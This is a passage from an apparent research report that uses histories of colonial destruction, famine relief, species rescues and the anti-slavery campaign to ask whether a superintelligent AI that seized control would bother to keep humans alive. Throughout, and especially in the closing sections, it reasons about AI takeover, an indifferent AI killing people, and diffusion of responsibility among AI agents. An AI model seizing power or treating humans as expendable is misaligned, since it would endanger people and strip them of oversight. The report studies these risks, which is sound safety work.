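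Meanwhile the reformers lost their allies in London. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, resigned in February 1839, and his deputy George Grey, who had sat on Buxton's committee, soon followed, according to *Philanthropy or Patronage?*. The colonists were gaining power over their own affairs. In August 1845 the New South Wales legislature appointed a committee to examine the condition of Aboriginal people and the protectorate, according to minutes published by Hunter Living Histories (2018). The protectorate ended in 1849. Victoria gained self-government in the 1850s. In *The Trial of Warri*, Furphy (2013) calls the effect on Aboriginal policy a "rupture".

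The Aboriginal population of Port Phillip was probably at least 10,000 in the mid-1830s. In 1877 officials counted 774 people in Victoria whom they considered to be of "pure descent", leaving out anyone with European ancestry. Disease and falling births account for much of the decline, and killings for a smaller but substantial part.

Concern in London was sincere enough to produce a frank report and fund five salaries, but never strong enough to make the government keep settlers off the land. That would have required troops and a quarrel with its own colonists, a much greater burden than spending £1,500 a year. The case therefore shows that a trivial sum could achieve little when people in the colony wanted something else, not that the government refused to spend it.

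### Newfoundland, Tierra del Fuego and the Chatham Islands

The Beothuk of Newfoundland probably numbered between 500 and 2,000 when Europeans arrived. Fishing crews and settlers occupied the bays and river mouths where the Beothuk had caught salmon, seals and seabirds, and hunger killed many of them inland. Trappers shot others. Tuberculosis spread among them, and in 1829 it killed Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists. Governors had forbidden the killings since 1769 but could not stop them. In 1793 the trader George Cartwright urged Parliament to protect the Beothuk and favored reserving part of the coast for them, but the government did not do so. A few bays would have been a small part of Newfoundland's fishery, so this is among the better examples of a people whom a government could have saved by giving up little, although the families who fished there would have had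 to move.

The Selk'nam of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, numbered 3,000 to 4,000 around 1880. Sheep companies then fenced the grasslands where the Selk'nam hunted guanaco, a wild relative of the llama. Ranchers hired men to shoot the Selk'nam, reportedly for about a pound a head. Chile allowed Catholic missionaries to house others on Dawson Island, where infections killed most of them. In 1919 the priest and anthropologist Martin Gusinde counted 279 survivors, and measles killed many of them in the 1920s.

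Chile and Argentina, which divided the islands between them, would have lost little rent by creating a large reserve, but the companies would have lost valuable pasture. Still, ranchers and Selk'nam could share the land to some extent. At Viamonte, on the Argentine side, the rancher Lucas Bridges employed Selk'nam and let them stay on the land. This gave them some protection from gunmen, though it did not protect them from measles.

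The conquerors of the Moriori had much less to spare. In late 1835 about 900 Māori, who had been driven from their own lands by war, sailed to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. About 1,700 Moriori lived there. They had an old law against killing, and their elders decided to keep it and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed between 200 and 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 disease, overwork, despair and a ban on marriage had reduced the Moriori to 101.

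The conquest itself is weak evidence that people destroy others even when sparing them would take little, because sharing the islands would have meant giving up a large part of what the conquerors hoped to own. The British Crown's neglect is stronger evidence. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but let the slavery continue for about twenty years, although sending a magistrate and a few constables would have cost it almost nothing. In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded more than 97 percent of the land to the conquerors, largely because they had conquered it.

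Newspapers and officials declared several of these peoples extinct while their descendants were still alive, usually because they counted only people without mixed ancestry. Truganini, whom they called the last Tasmanian, died in 1876. Families descended from Aboriginal women and European sealers were then living on nearby islands, and their descendants live in Tasmania today. Moriori and Selk'nam communities also survive, and Chile legally recognized the Selk'nam in 2023. Survival is least certain for the Beothuk. Mi'kmaq tradition holds that some of them joined other peoples, and in 2020 the geneticist Steven Carr found closely related DNA in living people. California has about 723,000 Native residents, according to Newsweek, though many have roots in other states.

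| People | Before | Later count | Today | Who would have given something up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Indians | About 150,000 (1846) | About 30,000 (1873) | About 110 federally recognized tribes | Miners, ranchers and buyers of forced labor |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000–15,000 (1803) | 47 from Flinders Island (1847), plus families elsewhere | About 30,000 residents identify as Indigenous, not all of Tasmanian descent | Sheep farmers |
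| Beothuk | 500–2,000 (around 1500) | None known to colonists after 1829 | Possible descendants in other peoples | Fishing families and trappers |
| Selk'nam | 3,000–4,000 (around 1880) | 279 (1919) | Nearly 4,000 in censuses of 2010 and 2017 | Sheep companies |
| Moriori | About 1,700 (1835) | 101 (1862) | About 1,000 in the 2018 census | Māori conquerors |

### Ireland, 1845 to 1851

The Irish famine followed a blight that ruined part of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Ireland was already part of the United Kingdom, then the richest large state in the world. About a million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people died, and at least another million left. Typhus, dysentery and other diseases killed more people than outright starvation did. Landlords evicted hundreds of thousands of people during and just after the famine, and many of them then died or emigrated. The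 government did not set out to kill anyone, and the main charge against it is neglect.

The Treasury spent between £7 million and £10 million on relief, depending on how one counts loans that it later wrote off. Irish taxpayers and landlords provided a similar amount. Even £10 million was less than 0.4 percent of the United Kingdom's national income over five years. Parliament had granted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the 1830s, and it spent nearly £70 million on the Crimean War in the 1850s.

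The government's soup kitchens also worked. In the summer of 1847 they fed about three million people a day, at a total cost of about £1.7 million. Feeding that many people for a full year might have cost £4 million or £5 million, less than a tenth of the government's annual revenue. But the government closed the kitchens that autumn and left relief mainly to Irish local taxes. Each district had to support its own poor, so tax rates were highest where people were least able to pay. A law passed that year denied public relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so many families had to give up their land to get food.

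More money could not have saved everyone. In the winter of 1846–47 food was scarce and imports took months to arrive, and medicine could do little against typhus. A financial crisis in 1847 also made Parliament less willing to spend. These excuses are weaker after 1847, when grain was much cheaper and people were still dying.

Historians disagree about the government's motives. The nationalist John Mitchel accused it of deliberate extermination, and Tim Pat Coogan has more recently called the famine genocide. Most historians reject this because they find no intention to kill. Mary Daly emphasizes how little a government of the 1840s could do. Cormac Ó Gráda blames doctrinaire neglect, and Christine Kinealy argues that the government had the means to save many more people and chose not to use them.

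Peter Gray gives more weight to the beliefs of influential ministers and officials, who thought that God had sent the blight as an opportunity to reform Irish society and that generous relief would make landlords and laborers dependent. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who oversaw relief, expressed similar views in 1848. If Gray is right, cheaper relief would have saved fewer lives than one might expect, because these men objected to its effect on the Irish as well as its cost.

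## When did powerful societies pay to preserve the weak?

Powerful societies have also kept alive species and peoples that they could easily have let die. Most of these rescues cost about as small a share of national income as those that came too late, or as those never attempted would have cost, so cost alone doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost far more, and historians still argue about why Britain kept it up.

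### Bison and condors

Perhaps 30 million bison lived in North America around 1800. Hide hunters killed nearly all that remained in the 1870s and early 1880s, and in 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday could account for only 1,091 on the continent. The US government had passed up a chance to slow the slaughter at little expense. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to limit it, but President Ulysses Grant let the bill lapse by not signing it. His interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written that he would not seriously regret losing the animal, because the Plains Indians who hunted it would then have to farm.

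By the 1890s the government had confined those peoples to reservations and no longer had that reason to want the bison gone. Congress set penalties for poaching in Yellowstone National Park in 1894. In 1902, when about two dozen bison survived there, it provided $15,000, about 0.00006% of the country's yearly income, to buy more from private ranches. In 1908 it provided about $40,000 for land and fences for a National Bison Range in Montana, and the American Bison Society, which Hornaday led, raised about $10,000 for the animals. The land came out of the Flathead Reservation. The tribes there had not agreed to sell it, and a court later found that the government had underpaid them, so they bore part of the cost.

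Congress could buy bison only because a few ranchers had caught calves during the slaughter. Some pitied the animals, and others hoped to sell them or cross them with cattle. Commercial ranches now hold about 400,000 bison, and roughly 20,000 live in herds kept for conservation. Nobody has restored the great free herds, which would mean taking much of the plains back from farmers.

The California condor, a vulture, was down to 22 birds in 1982. Many condors had died of lead poisoning after eating bullet fragments in carcasses. The US Fish and Wildlife Service eventually decided to capture every remaining wild bird. Some conservationists thought it better for the species to die out in the wild than to live in cages, and the National Audubon Society sued to stop the capture. An appeals court sided with the agency in 1986, and its staff caught the last wild condor in April 1987, when only 27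 were alive.

Government agencies, zoos and donors had spent more than $35 million on the condor by the early 2000s. In 2007 the program cost about $2 million, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ of US GDP, slightly below the share estimated earlier for a captive colony of Christmas Island pipistrelles. Like the Australians, Americans disagreed about capture, but an agency with the authority to order it did so before the birds died out. More than 500 condors are alive today, and most live in the wild. They still need treatment for lead, and California's hunters have had to give up lead ammunition.

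### How many extinctions has conservation prevented?

These rescues could be rare exceptions. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, tried to count the bird and mammal species that would have gone extinct between 1993 and 2020 without help. They began with species in the most serious categories of the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. Of those not already confined to captivity, 631 had fewer than 250 mature individuals at some point after 1993. Only 73 of the 631 faced continuing threats and received conservation help, and specialists narrowed these to 60.

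Nobody can observe what would have happened to these 60 species without help, so Bolam and colleagues asked 28 bird experts and 26 mammal experts how likely each species would have been to go extinct in the wild by 2020 if all conservation work had stopped in 1993. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them in private, a procedure called the Delphi method. The lower count includes species whose median best estimate was at least 90 percent, and the upper count includes those above 50 percent. Both counts automatically include nine species that had survived only in captivity at some time in the period.

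Conservation saved an estimated 21 to 32 bird species and 7 to 16 mammal species from extinction, or 28 to 48 species in all. Another 15 species died out or very probably died out in those years, so without conservation there would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as many extinctions. Roxburgh, in *At least 28 extinctions have been prevented by conservation action*, names the Iberian lynx and Przewalski's horse among the survivors.

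All the experts were co-authors of the paper, and many worked for conservation organizations, so they may have been inclined to think that conservation works. The count also includes species that may soon be lost, such as the vaquita, a Mexican porpoise with about six individuals left in 2018. But it leaves out every reptile, fish, insect and plant. For the argument from low cost, the most important gap is that Bolam and colleagues did not know what anyone had spent on each species, so they could not check whether the species that survived had been cheaper to save than the ones that died out. They recommend that comparison for future research.

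### Three lizards on Christmas Island

The reptiles of Christmas Island come close to a controlled comparison. Several species collapsed after the 1980s, probably because of Asian wolf snakes, which had reached the island by accident. In 2009 and 2010, around the time the pipistrelle disappeared, national park staff caught more than 60 blue-tailed skinks and more than 40 Lister's geckos and began breeding them, with a second colony at Taronga Zoo in Sydney. Nobody has seen either species in the wild on Christmas Island since 2012. Each species soon numbered more than a thousand in captivity. Since 2019, staff have released blue-tailed skinks on small islands in the Cocos (Keeling) group, which have no wolf snakes.

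The staff also looked for forest skinks, but they caught only a few females and no males, so the species died out. All three lizards were small and lived on the same island under the care of the same agency, and a colony of forest skinks would have cost about as much as a colony of blue-tailed skinks. The agency was willing to pay for all three, but it started too late to save the forest skink, three years after its own expert had tried to get the species listed.

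### Leaving people alone in India and Brazil

North Sentinel, an island about 10 kilometers wide in the Bay of Bengal, is home to the Sentinelese, whose language no outsider speaks. The island has been a tribal reserve under Indian law since the 1950s, and nobody may come within five kilometers of it. Officials still visited from the 1960s to the 1990s to leave gifts, which the Sentinelese accepted. According to Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone*, India stopped these visits once the risk of an epidemic became clear. Contact had already devastated the neighboring Great Andamanese peoples. Their numbers fell by as much as 99 percent, according to Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples.

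India gives up little by keeping the rule. The island is about 0.002 percent of the country's land, and the main burdens are the patrols and the loss of some fishing grounds. On Great Nicobar, in the same island chain, the government wants to build a port, an airport and a new city. It has pressed ahead despite critics' warnings that the project could destroy the Shompen people, most of whom avoid contact.

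The policy for North Sentinel is under pressure too. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026) reports that police arrested two fishermen in the surrounding waters in February 2026. In 2025 they arrested an American who had landed for five minutes, hoping to become a YouTube star. He served 25 days in jail and paid a $161 fine. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who joined official visits between 1986 and 2004, now argues for carefully regulated meetings, so that somebody can warn the islanders about intruders. Survival International answers that the Sentinelese have made clear they do not want contact.

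Both sides want the Sentinelese to survive, but they disagree about what that requires. A rule against contact keeps out most infections, but also keeps out doctors if one arrives anyway. The government puts the population at about 50, so a single outbreak could kill everyone. Sapiens adds that outsiders can't be sure what the islanders want, since nobody can ask them.

Brazil has followed a no-contact policy since its 1988 constitution. The best-known case is a man outsiders called Tanaru, or the Man of the Hole. Attackers had killed the rest of his people in a series of massacres, and he lived alone for more than 25 years, refusing contact even with other Indigenous groups. Brazil kept more than 8,000 hectares closed for him (Prensa Latina, 2025), about a hundred-thousandth of the country. Farmers wanted the land, which had soybean plantations on every side.

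The last Tanaru man died in 2022, and farmers then tried to claim the land. They invaded his burial site more than once, according to Mongabay's *Brazil Supreme Court creates park to honor last man of the Tanaru* (2025). The Supreme Court approved a national park there instead. Opening the land after his death would have given the people who profited from the massacres what they wanted. The ruling removes that reward, which may protect other small groups. But the state began protecting the Tanaru only when one of them was left.

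Protection is also slow for peoples who are still alive. In 2026 Brazilian officials began marking the boundaries of a 410,000-hectare territory for the uncontacted Kawahiva, after a 27-year wait. *Official marking land Brazil's uncontacted Kawahiva people begins after 27 year wait* describes legal challenges from groups linked to agribusiness and threats from armed groups. Congress has also tried to restrict Indigenous land rights. In December 2025, six of the Supreme Court's ten judges voted to treat those rights as a part of the constitution that lawmakers cannot remove, according to The Star's *Brazil's Supreme Court votes to affirm Indigenous land rights* (2025).

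In an October 2025 report, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples worldwide, most of them in the Amazon, and warned that half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies act. As a campaign group, it has reason to stress the danger, and people who avoid outsiders are hard to count. Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples has confirmed only about a quarter of the isolated groups in its records. But the main threats the report describes are loggers, miners and ranchers, who are easier to observe.

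### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Rescuing a bird costs a rich country about a millionth of its income, or less. Britain gave up far more when it banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. At the start, British ships carried 52 percent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the effort took about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year.

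| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
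| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total according to Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95 percent. The difference from the stated total equals the lost exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out because those exports overlap with supplies to slave traders.

The historian Alan Lester objects to quoting the total as the cost of the Royal Navy's patrols, because only the first row covers them. Most of the rest is profit that Britain might have made by continuing to trade in slaves and exploit them, and giving up the profits of a crime is hard to call generous. But forgone gains should count in a comparison with an AI, because they are also most of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity. The estimates of forgone profit are much less certain than the first row, because they depend on how British trade would have grown without abolition.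 Still, the first row alone is 500,000 times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as his ceiling for keeping the Earth intact.

French and American observers suspected at the time that Britain's real aim was control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape reply that its new bases in West Africa had almost no use beyond suppressing the slave trade, and that the trade Britain hoped for in other goods did not develop. They also reject Eric Williams's argument that Britain had little to lose because sugar slavery was already in decline. Some Britons knew that ending the slave trade could cost them money. In a 1789 petition against it, 769 Sheffield cutlers said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

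Concern for Africans as fellow human beings doesn't explain the campaign well either. Most Britons thought slavery was immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but no significant group pressed for action until the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape trace the change to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Dissenters also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as one corrupt system that oppressed them at home. They were never a majority, but they had influence because politics was closely balanced. Conservatives could accept abolition in 1807 more easily than electoral reform, and after 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters.

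Lester takes this to mean that self-interest drove the policy. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology best explained how members of Parliament voted on whether to end the patrols. The two findings are compatible, because party politics can explain why the government listened to people who insisted on the policy out of moral and religious conviction.

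Scholars also disagree about how much the patrols achieved. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them, though Britain then made many of those people serve as apprentices, soldiers or contract laborers. The historian David Eltis thinks the navy did very little to end the trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of it, but their figure includes the effect of the British pressure that led Brazil and Cuba to enforce their own bans.

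The patrols peaked in the late 1840s and early 1850s, during the Irish famine, when they occupied more than 14 percent of the fleet. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron, less than three years after the government had closed the soup kitchens that were feeding three million people a day. Running the kitchens for a full year would have cost a smaller share of national income than Kaufmann and Pape estimate the campaign against the slave trade cost each year.

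### Foreign aid and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid is the closest governments come to budget-share caring, because rich countries now regularly give a share of their income to poorer ones. In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count. That share is 2.6 million times one billionth.

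Not all of this aid was benevolence toward the world's poorest people. About 13 percent paid for refugees inside the donor countries, and much of the rest served foreign policy, including support for Ukraine. Direct aid from donor governments to the least developed countries was $23.5 billion, or about 0.035 percent of the donors' income, which is still 350,000 times one billionth of that income.

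Donor countries gave 0.34 percent of their national income as aid in 2024, the OECD (2026) reported in April. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 percent in a year, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Aid fell even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes the donors' shift toward military spending.

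*ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (OECD, 2026) projects that aid will fall further, from 0.25 percent of donors' income in 2025 to 0.23 percent in 2026 and 0.21 percent by 2028, on a slightly different measure that subtracts loan repayments. If donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, aid would grow by 1.4 percent in 2026, but the OECD expects it to shrink by 6.9 percent. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) adds that donors are delivering the remaining money less effectively.

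Aid could fall a thousandfold and still be far more than a billionth of the donors' income, but much smaller cuts can harm people who depend on a particular program. About 60 percent of Malawi's health spending comes from abroad, and the OECD expects direct health aid to the country to fall by half between 2024 and 2026.

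## What made the difference, and does it carry over to an AI?

If cost decided who survives, the cheapest rescues would come first. American spending on endangered species is a good place to check, because every year the government gives Congress a breakdown of what it spent on each protected species. In the 1990s two economists, Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman, worked out how a sensible Noah would fill an ark that was too small, and then looked at how US agencies had filled theirs. In the rule that Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, propose, a species' priority is

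(*D* + *U*) × Δ*P*/*C*

Here *D* is how distinct the species is from its relatives, *U* is the use or pleasure people get from it, Δ*P* is how much a rescue would raise its chance of survival, and *C* is what the rescue costs. A rescue that does the same good for a tenth of the money gets ten times the priority.

The agencies instead gave more weight to an animal's size and class than to its distinctiveness, and spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction than on those at higher risk, according to Metrick and Weitzman's *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*. Between 1989 and 1991, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1999), governments spent $12.6 million on the grizzly bear, which has healthy populations in Alaska and Canada, and less than $10,000 on the sand skink, a small Florida lizard in real danger of extinction.

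Other researchers have since repeated the analysis with more data. The Fish and Wildlife Service ranks species on an 18-step priority scale and is supposed to use conflict with economic development only to break ties. Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, found that in practice such conflict affected funding more than 25 times as much as one step on the scale did. A species at the bottom of the scale that conflicted with development therefore got more money than one at the top that didn't. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, studied spending from 1993 to 2016 and found a more sensible pattern. Each step up a three-step threat scale increased a species' funding by about 15 percent. But conflict with development still increased it by about 30 percent, and a plant got about 84 percent less than an otherwise similar amphibian. Chinook salmon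 and steelhead trout received nearly a third of the total.

These regressions do not include what each species would have cost to save. *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery* compares spending with the budgets that recovery plans recommended, and its results make it hard to believe that the sand skink needed only $10,000 and that big animals in busy places simply needed more. Some plans received more than the recommended amount and achieved little, while many cheap rescues went short of money. According to the paper, the surplus from these "costly yet futile" plans could have covered the shortfalls of more than 180 other species.

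The public also had a motive to conserve species. For 36 protected species, Moore and colleagues compared spending on conservation with what Americans said in surveys they would pay for it. The survey totals were higher for the vast majority of species, and under looser assumptions they were typically 10 to 100 times higher. People may overstate what they would pay, but even after a heavy discount for this, the public was willing to pay considerably more than was spent.

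### Six pairs of cases

Even if a stronger party wants to save a group, several things could prevent the group's survival. The table pairs a group that a stronger party destroyed or neglected with one that it kept or helped. A condition is not necessary for survival if some group survived without it, and not sufficient if some group was lost despite it.

| Condition | Lost or abandoned | Kept or helped | Necessary for survival? |
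|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wanted the group itself to continue | Great auk | Bison | Apparently yes |
| Those people could decide, or could get a decision | Christmas Island pipistrelle | Orange-bellied parrot | Apparently yes |
| They acted in time | Forest skink | Blue-tailed skink | Yes |
| The government kept out rivals who gained from destruction | Aboriginal peoples of Port Phillip | The last Tanaru man | Only where such rivals existed |
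| The concern lasted | Irish famine relief | Campaign against the slave trade | Only where the need continued |
| The rescue was what the group wanted | Aboriginal Tasmanians on Flinders Island | Sentinelese | No, but it helped |

Collectors prized great auks but were satisfied with dead specimens, so their interest did not protect the birds. The ranchers who caught bison calves had mixed motives, and some only hoped to sell the animals, but all of them needed a living herd. So a motive can protect a group without being kind, as long as it can be satisfied only if the group survives. Usefulness protected peoples poorly. Settlers in California and the conquerors of the Moriori wanted live workers but had no wish for the peoples themselves to continue. They broke up families or banned marriage, which helped cause the collapse of the Native Californian and Moriori populations.

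The pipistrelle and the parrot were under the same federal government and national law, and researchers told officials about both declines. Martin and colleagues divide a decision into seven stages, from gathering information to ending a policy, and find that the two cases diverged where advice should have led to action. The bat had well-informed advocates, but none of them had the authority to order a response. The parrot had a recovery team, set up in 1983, with members from the agencies that would have to act. In March 2010 the team learned that the wild birds would probably be gone in three to five years. Its members began capturing young birds within a day, drafted a plan within three weeks and took in 21 more juveniles the next season.

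The parrot was also the easier case, since about 170 birds were already in captivity and nobody had to approve a new kind of program. The decision also came seven months after the last pipistrelle call, so the officials may have learned from that failure. A second pair of species supports the same conclusion. According to Martin and colleagues, the California condor declined from 150 birds to 27 during sixty years of top-down management, until a person who knew the birds closely took the lead in the 1980s. The po'ouli in Hawaii never had such a leader with the power to act. The condor's managers had formal authority all along, which suggests that authority isn't enough without knowledge and a willingness to use it.

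Martin and colleagues list four choices the government had for the pipistrelle in 2006: start captive breeding, keep studying the threats, openly give up on the bat and spend the money elsewhere, or put off deciding. It ended up putting off the decision, though no record shows that anyone preferred to. Woinarski and colleagues add that the environment minister was formally responsible for threatened species, but that Australian law set out no clear chain of responsibility below the minister and did not require anyone to carry out a recovery plan.

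The two skinks are the clearest comparison, since they differed mainly in how many animals were left when staff went looking. People often start a rescue late, partly because they tend to avoid the worst cases. *Too threatened to try* finds this avoidance among scientists who study rays and skates. The Java stingaree, a small, plain ray of shallow water, had been known since 1864 and listed as critically endangered since 2006, but it died out with hardly any research on it. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* finds no recorded conservation action for 5,193 of 12,574 threatened animal species, including 1,324 that are critically endangered.

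Rivals can't explain every loss, since nobody profited from the death of the last pipistrelles or melomys. Where people did want the land, Brazil kept farmers off 8,000 hectares to protect one man, while the British government could not keep sheep off Port Phillip. But the Brazilian reserve was tiny compared with the Port Phillip grasslands, and Brazil had courts and police within reach.

Ireland and the slave trade make a better comparison, because the same Parliament dealt with both in the same years. It kept up the expensive naval campaign against the slave trade but let the cheaper famine relief in Ireland lapse. Determined voters supported the naval campaign, while several of the officials in charge of Irish relief distrusted relief itself. Lasting concern matters less when a rescue can be finished. Bison herds mostly look after themselves once they have land and fences, but condors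 still need treatment for lead poisoning. Humans living beside an AI's industry would be more like the condors, because the AI would have to limit its waste heat for as long as the industry ran.

Removal to Flinders Island was not what the Tasmanians had agreed to, but a competent jailer could have prevented many of the deaths there. It is therefore possible to keep people alive while ignoring what they want. But ignoring them means losing the knowledge of the people who best know what they need, and it affects whether they would call the result a rescue.

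### How much weight can a dozen cases bear?

Testing the conditions against these pairs is circular because the conditions came from the same histories, so we should expect them to fit. A proper test would use a new sample of species and peoples, chosen before anyone looked at what had happened to them. Nobody has done that for the whole range of cases here.

Three of the pairs also compare a nineteenth-century loss with a later rescue, so changing values may explain some of the difference. The Sentinelese fared better than the Tasmanians partly because India's officials knew about infection and lived after the end of empire. Changing values are a much weaker explanation for the pairs from a single period (the skinks, the bat and the parrot, and the two British campaigns), which concern timing, authority and persistence. The evidence that somebody must want the group to continue is less clear-cut,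 though it is hard to think of a deliberate rescue that nobody wanted.

The sample is also skewed toward famous cases, because writers remember the last great auk and the last Tanaru man but seldom record the many small groups that a powerful neighbor left alone without thinking about it. For each of thirteen risks from superintelligence, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* openly looks for precedents in which a similar pattern did serious harm, such as Pizarro in Peru, Portugal's fortified trading posts and the brown tree snakes of Guam. Such a list can show that a kind of disaster is possible, but not how often strong parties spare weak ones, because the search left out the cases in which they did.

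### One AI with no settlers and no dissenters

A single AI with effectively all power would avoid several of these failures. It would have no colonists pursuing their own interests on a distant frontier, and no minister waiting for an expert group. If it wanted humans to survive, the part of it that knew about the danger could presumably act at once.

Attention would also be much less scarce for an AI. A captive colony of pipistrelles would have cost about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of Australia's GDP. The same share of the minister's 2,000-hour working year is about a second and a half. A rich country can easily find money for small causes, but each cause also needs someone senior to think about it for a while, and economic growth doesn't reduce the time that takes. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt writes that human organizations almost never do a good job on very small, cheap priorities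 unconnected with their other work, partly because of transaction costs, and that AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to handle them. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about keeping humans alive and never get around to it.

He is probably right about that for a single AI. Eight billion people would be harder to overlook than a 3.5-gram bat, and an AI planning where to put its factories would keep encountering them. It could also assign a copy of itself solely to look after them. The remaining objection is that the human record of neglect came from societies in which some people did care.

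The conquerors of Tasmania and California belonged to the same species as their victims. They could recognize their victims' grief and fear, learn their languages and have children with them. None of this stopped the killing, but it led some ministers, missionaries and witnesses to try to stop it. A powerful AI might have no equivalent of these people, and the historical cases can't settle whether training on human writing would provide one.

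A large society also contains many different opinions. While President Grant was letting the bison bill lapse, a few ranchers were free to catch bison calves without anyone's agreement. Yakovlev asked for a limit on hunting sea cows, and Cartwright asked for a reserve for the Beothuk. Both failed, but such people turn up in case after case, and occasionally one of them has the means to act alone. A single AI has no minority of this kind, and a million copies of it might not either. The same lack of internal disagreement explains the absence of both unruly settlers and kindly ranchers.

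This makes the outcome more all-or-nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a human society nearly always contains someone who wants a weaker group to survive, and that this person gets their way one time in three. Suppose also that an AI that wanted humans to survive would nearly always manage it. Then the AI would be safer to live under than the human society only if the chance that it cared was above one in three. We can learn a lot from the history of neglect about how often caring people get their way, but very little about how likely an AI is to care.

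### Two hopeful readings of history

Some people find moral progress reassuring. Most countries that once seized other peoples' land now condemn having done so, and an AI that absorbed its makers' ethics would presumably absorb the modern version. Some evidence supports this view. India leaves North Sentinel alone, Brazil's 1988 constitution changed how the state treats isolated peoples, and conservation has prevented dozens of extinctions since 1993.

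Much of this kindness came late, however, once it no longer required much sacrifice, as with the bison and the Tanaru. It is hard to tell from such cases whether people came to care more or just had less to lose.

If stronger parties became more generous merely because they had less to lose, that favors the argument from low cost, because a steady, modest concern would be enough once they had little to give up. But they took what they wanted first and grew generous afterwards, so the weaker parties had to survive the interval. A superintelligence that took over would have the fewest resources just afterwards, when people would be most in its way. Progress can also reverse, as it did with foreign aid in 2025, and it has depended on weaker groups and their allies being able to vote, sue and complain. Humans would have few such powers under an AI that had taken control. Concern for a species'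 survival also doesn't guarantee decent treatment of its members. Farmed chickens, for example, are often treated badly even though chickens are in no danger of extinction.

A second hopeful claim is that, across the living world, parties with very unequal power and conflicting aims usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Humans protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops, swim around jellyfish because fighting them is not worth the trouble, and ignore plankton. Deliberate extermination is rare relative to the number of species on Earth.

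The count is accurate but includes many species whose habitat humans have never wanted. The relevant cases for an AI that begins on Earth and expands are those in which the stronger party moved into the weaker one's home, and the record in those cases is far worse. Each of the three peaceful outcomes also depends on a condition. Bees are safe while people have no cheaper way to pollinate crops. To be safe in the same way, humans would need to supply something that a superintelligence could not easily make for itself. Avoidance requires somewhere to go, and the Beothuk had only the interior of Newfoundland, where food was scarce. Indifference protects plankton only until someone's waste reaches the water, and the standard account of how an indifferent AI would kill people is very similar.

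Defenders of this claim add that greater ability should leave the odds roughly unchanged, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing. That would follow only if all three became easier at the same rate and the stronger party didn't prefer any of them. The telegraph and the railroad could have helped game wardens as well as pigeon hunters, but the hunters were the ones with a reason to use them.

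### When many AIs share the work

So far this report has treated the AI as a single agent. If many AIs shared power, each might care a little about humans but assume that another was responsible for their survival, as people in a large agency did with the pipistrelle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and there is now some direct evidence of it in AI systems.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, about 30 times for each model and arrangement. In one job the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested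 the finished program on 100 others.

No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95 percent meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient even if the program treated no one unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose how many lives to give up to save money, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the standard.

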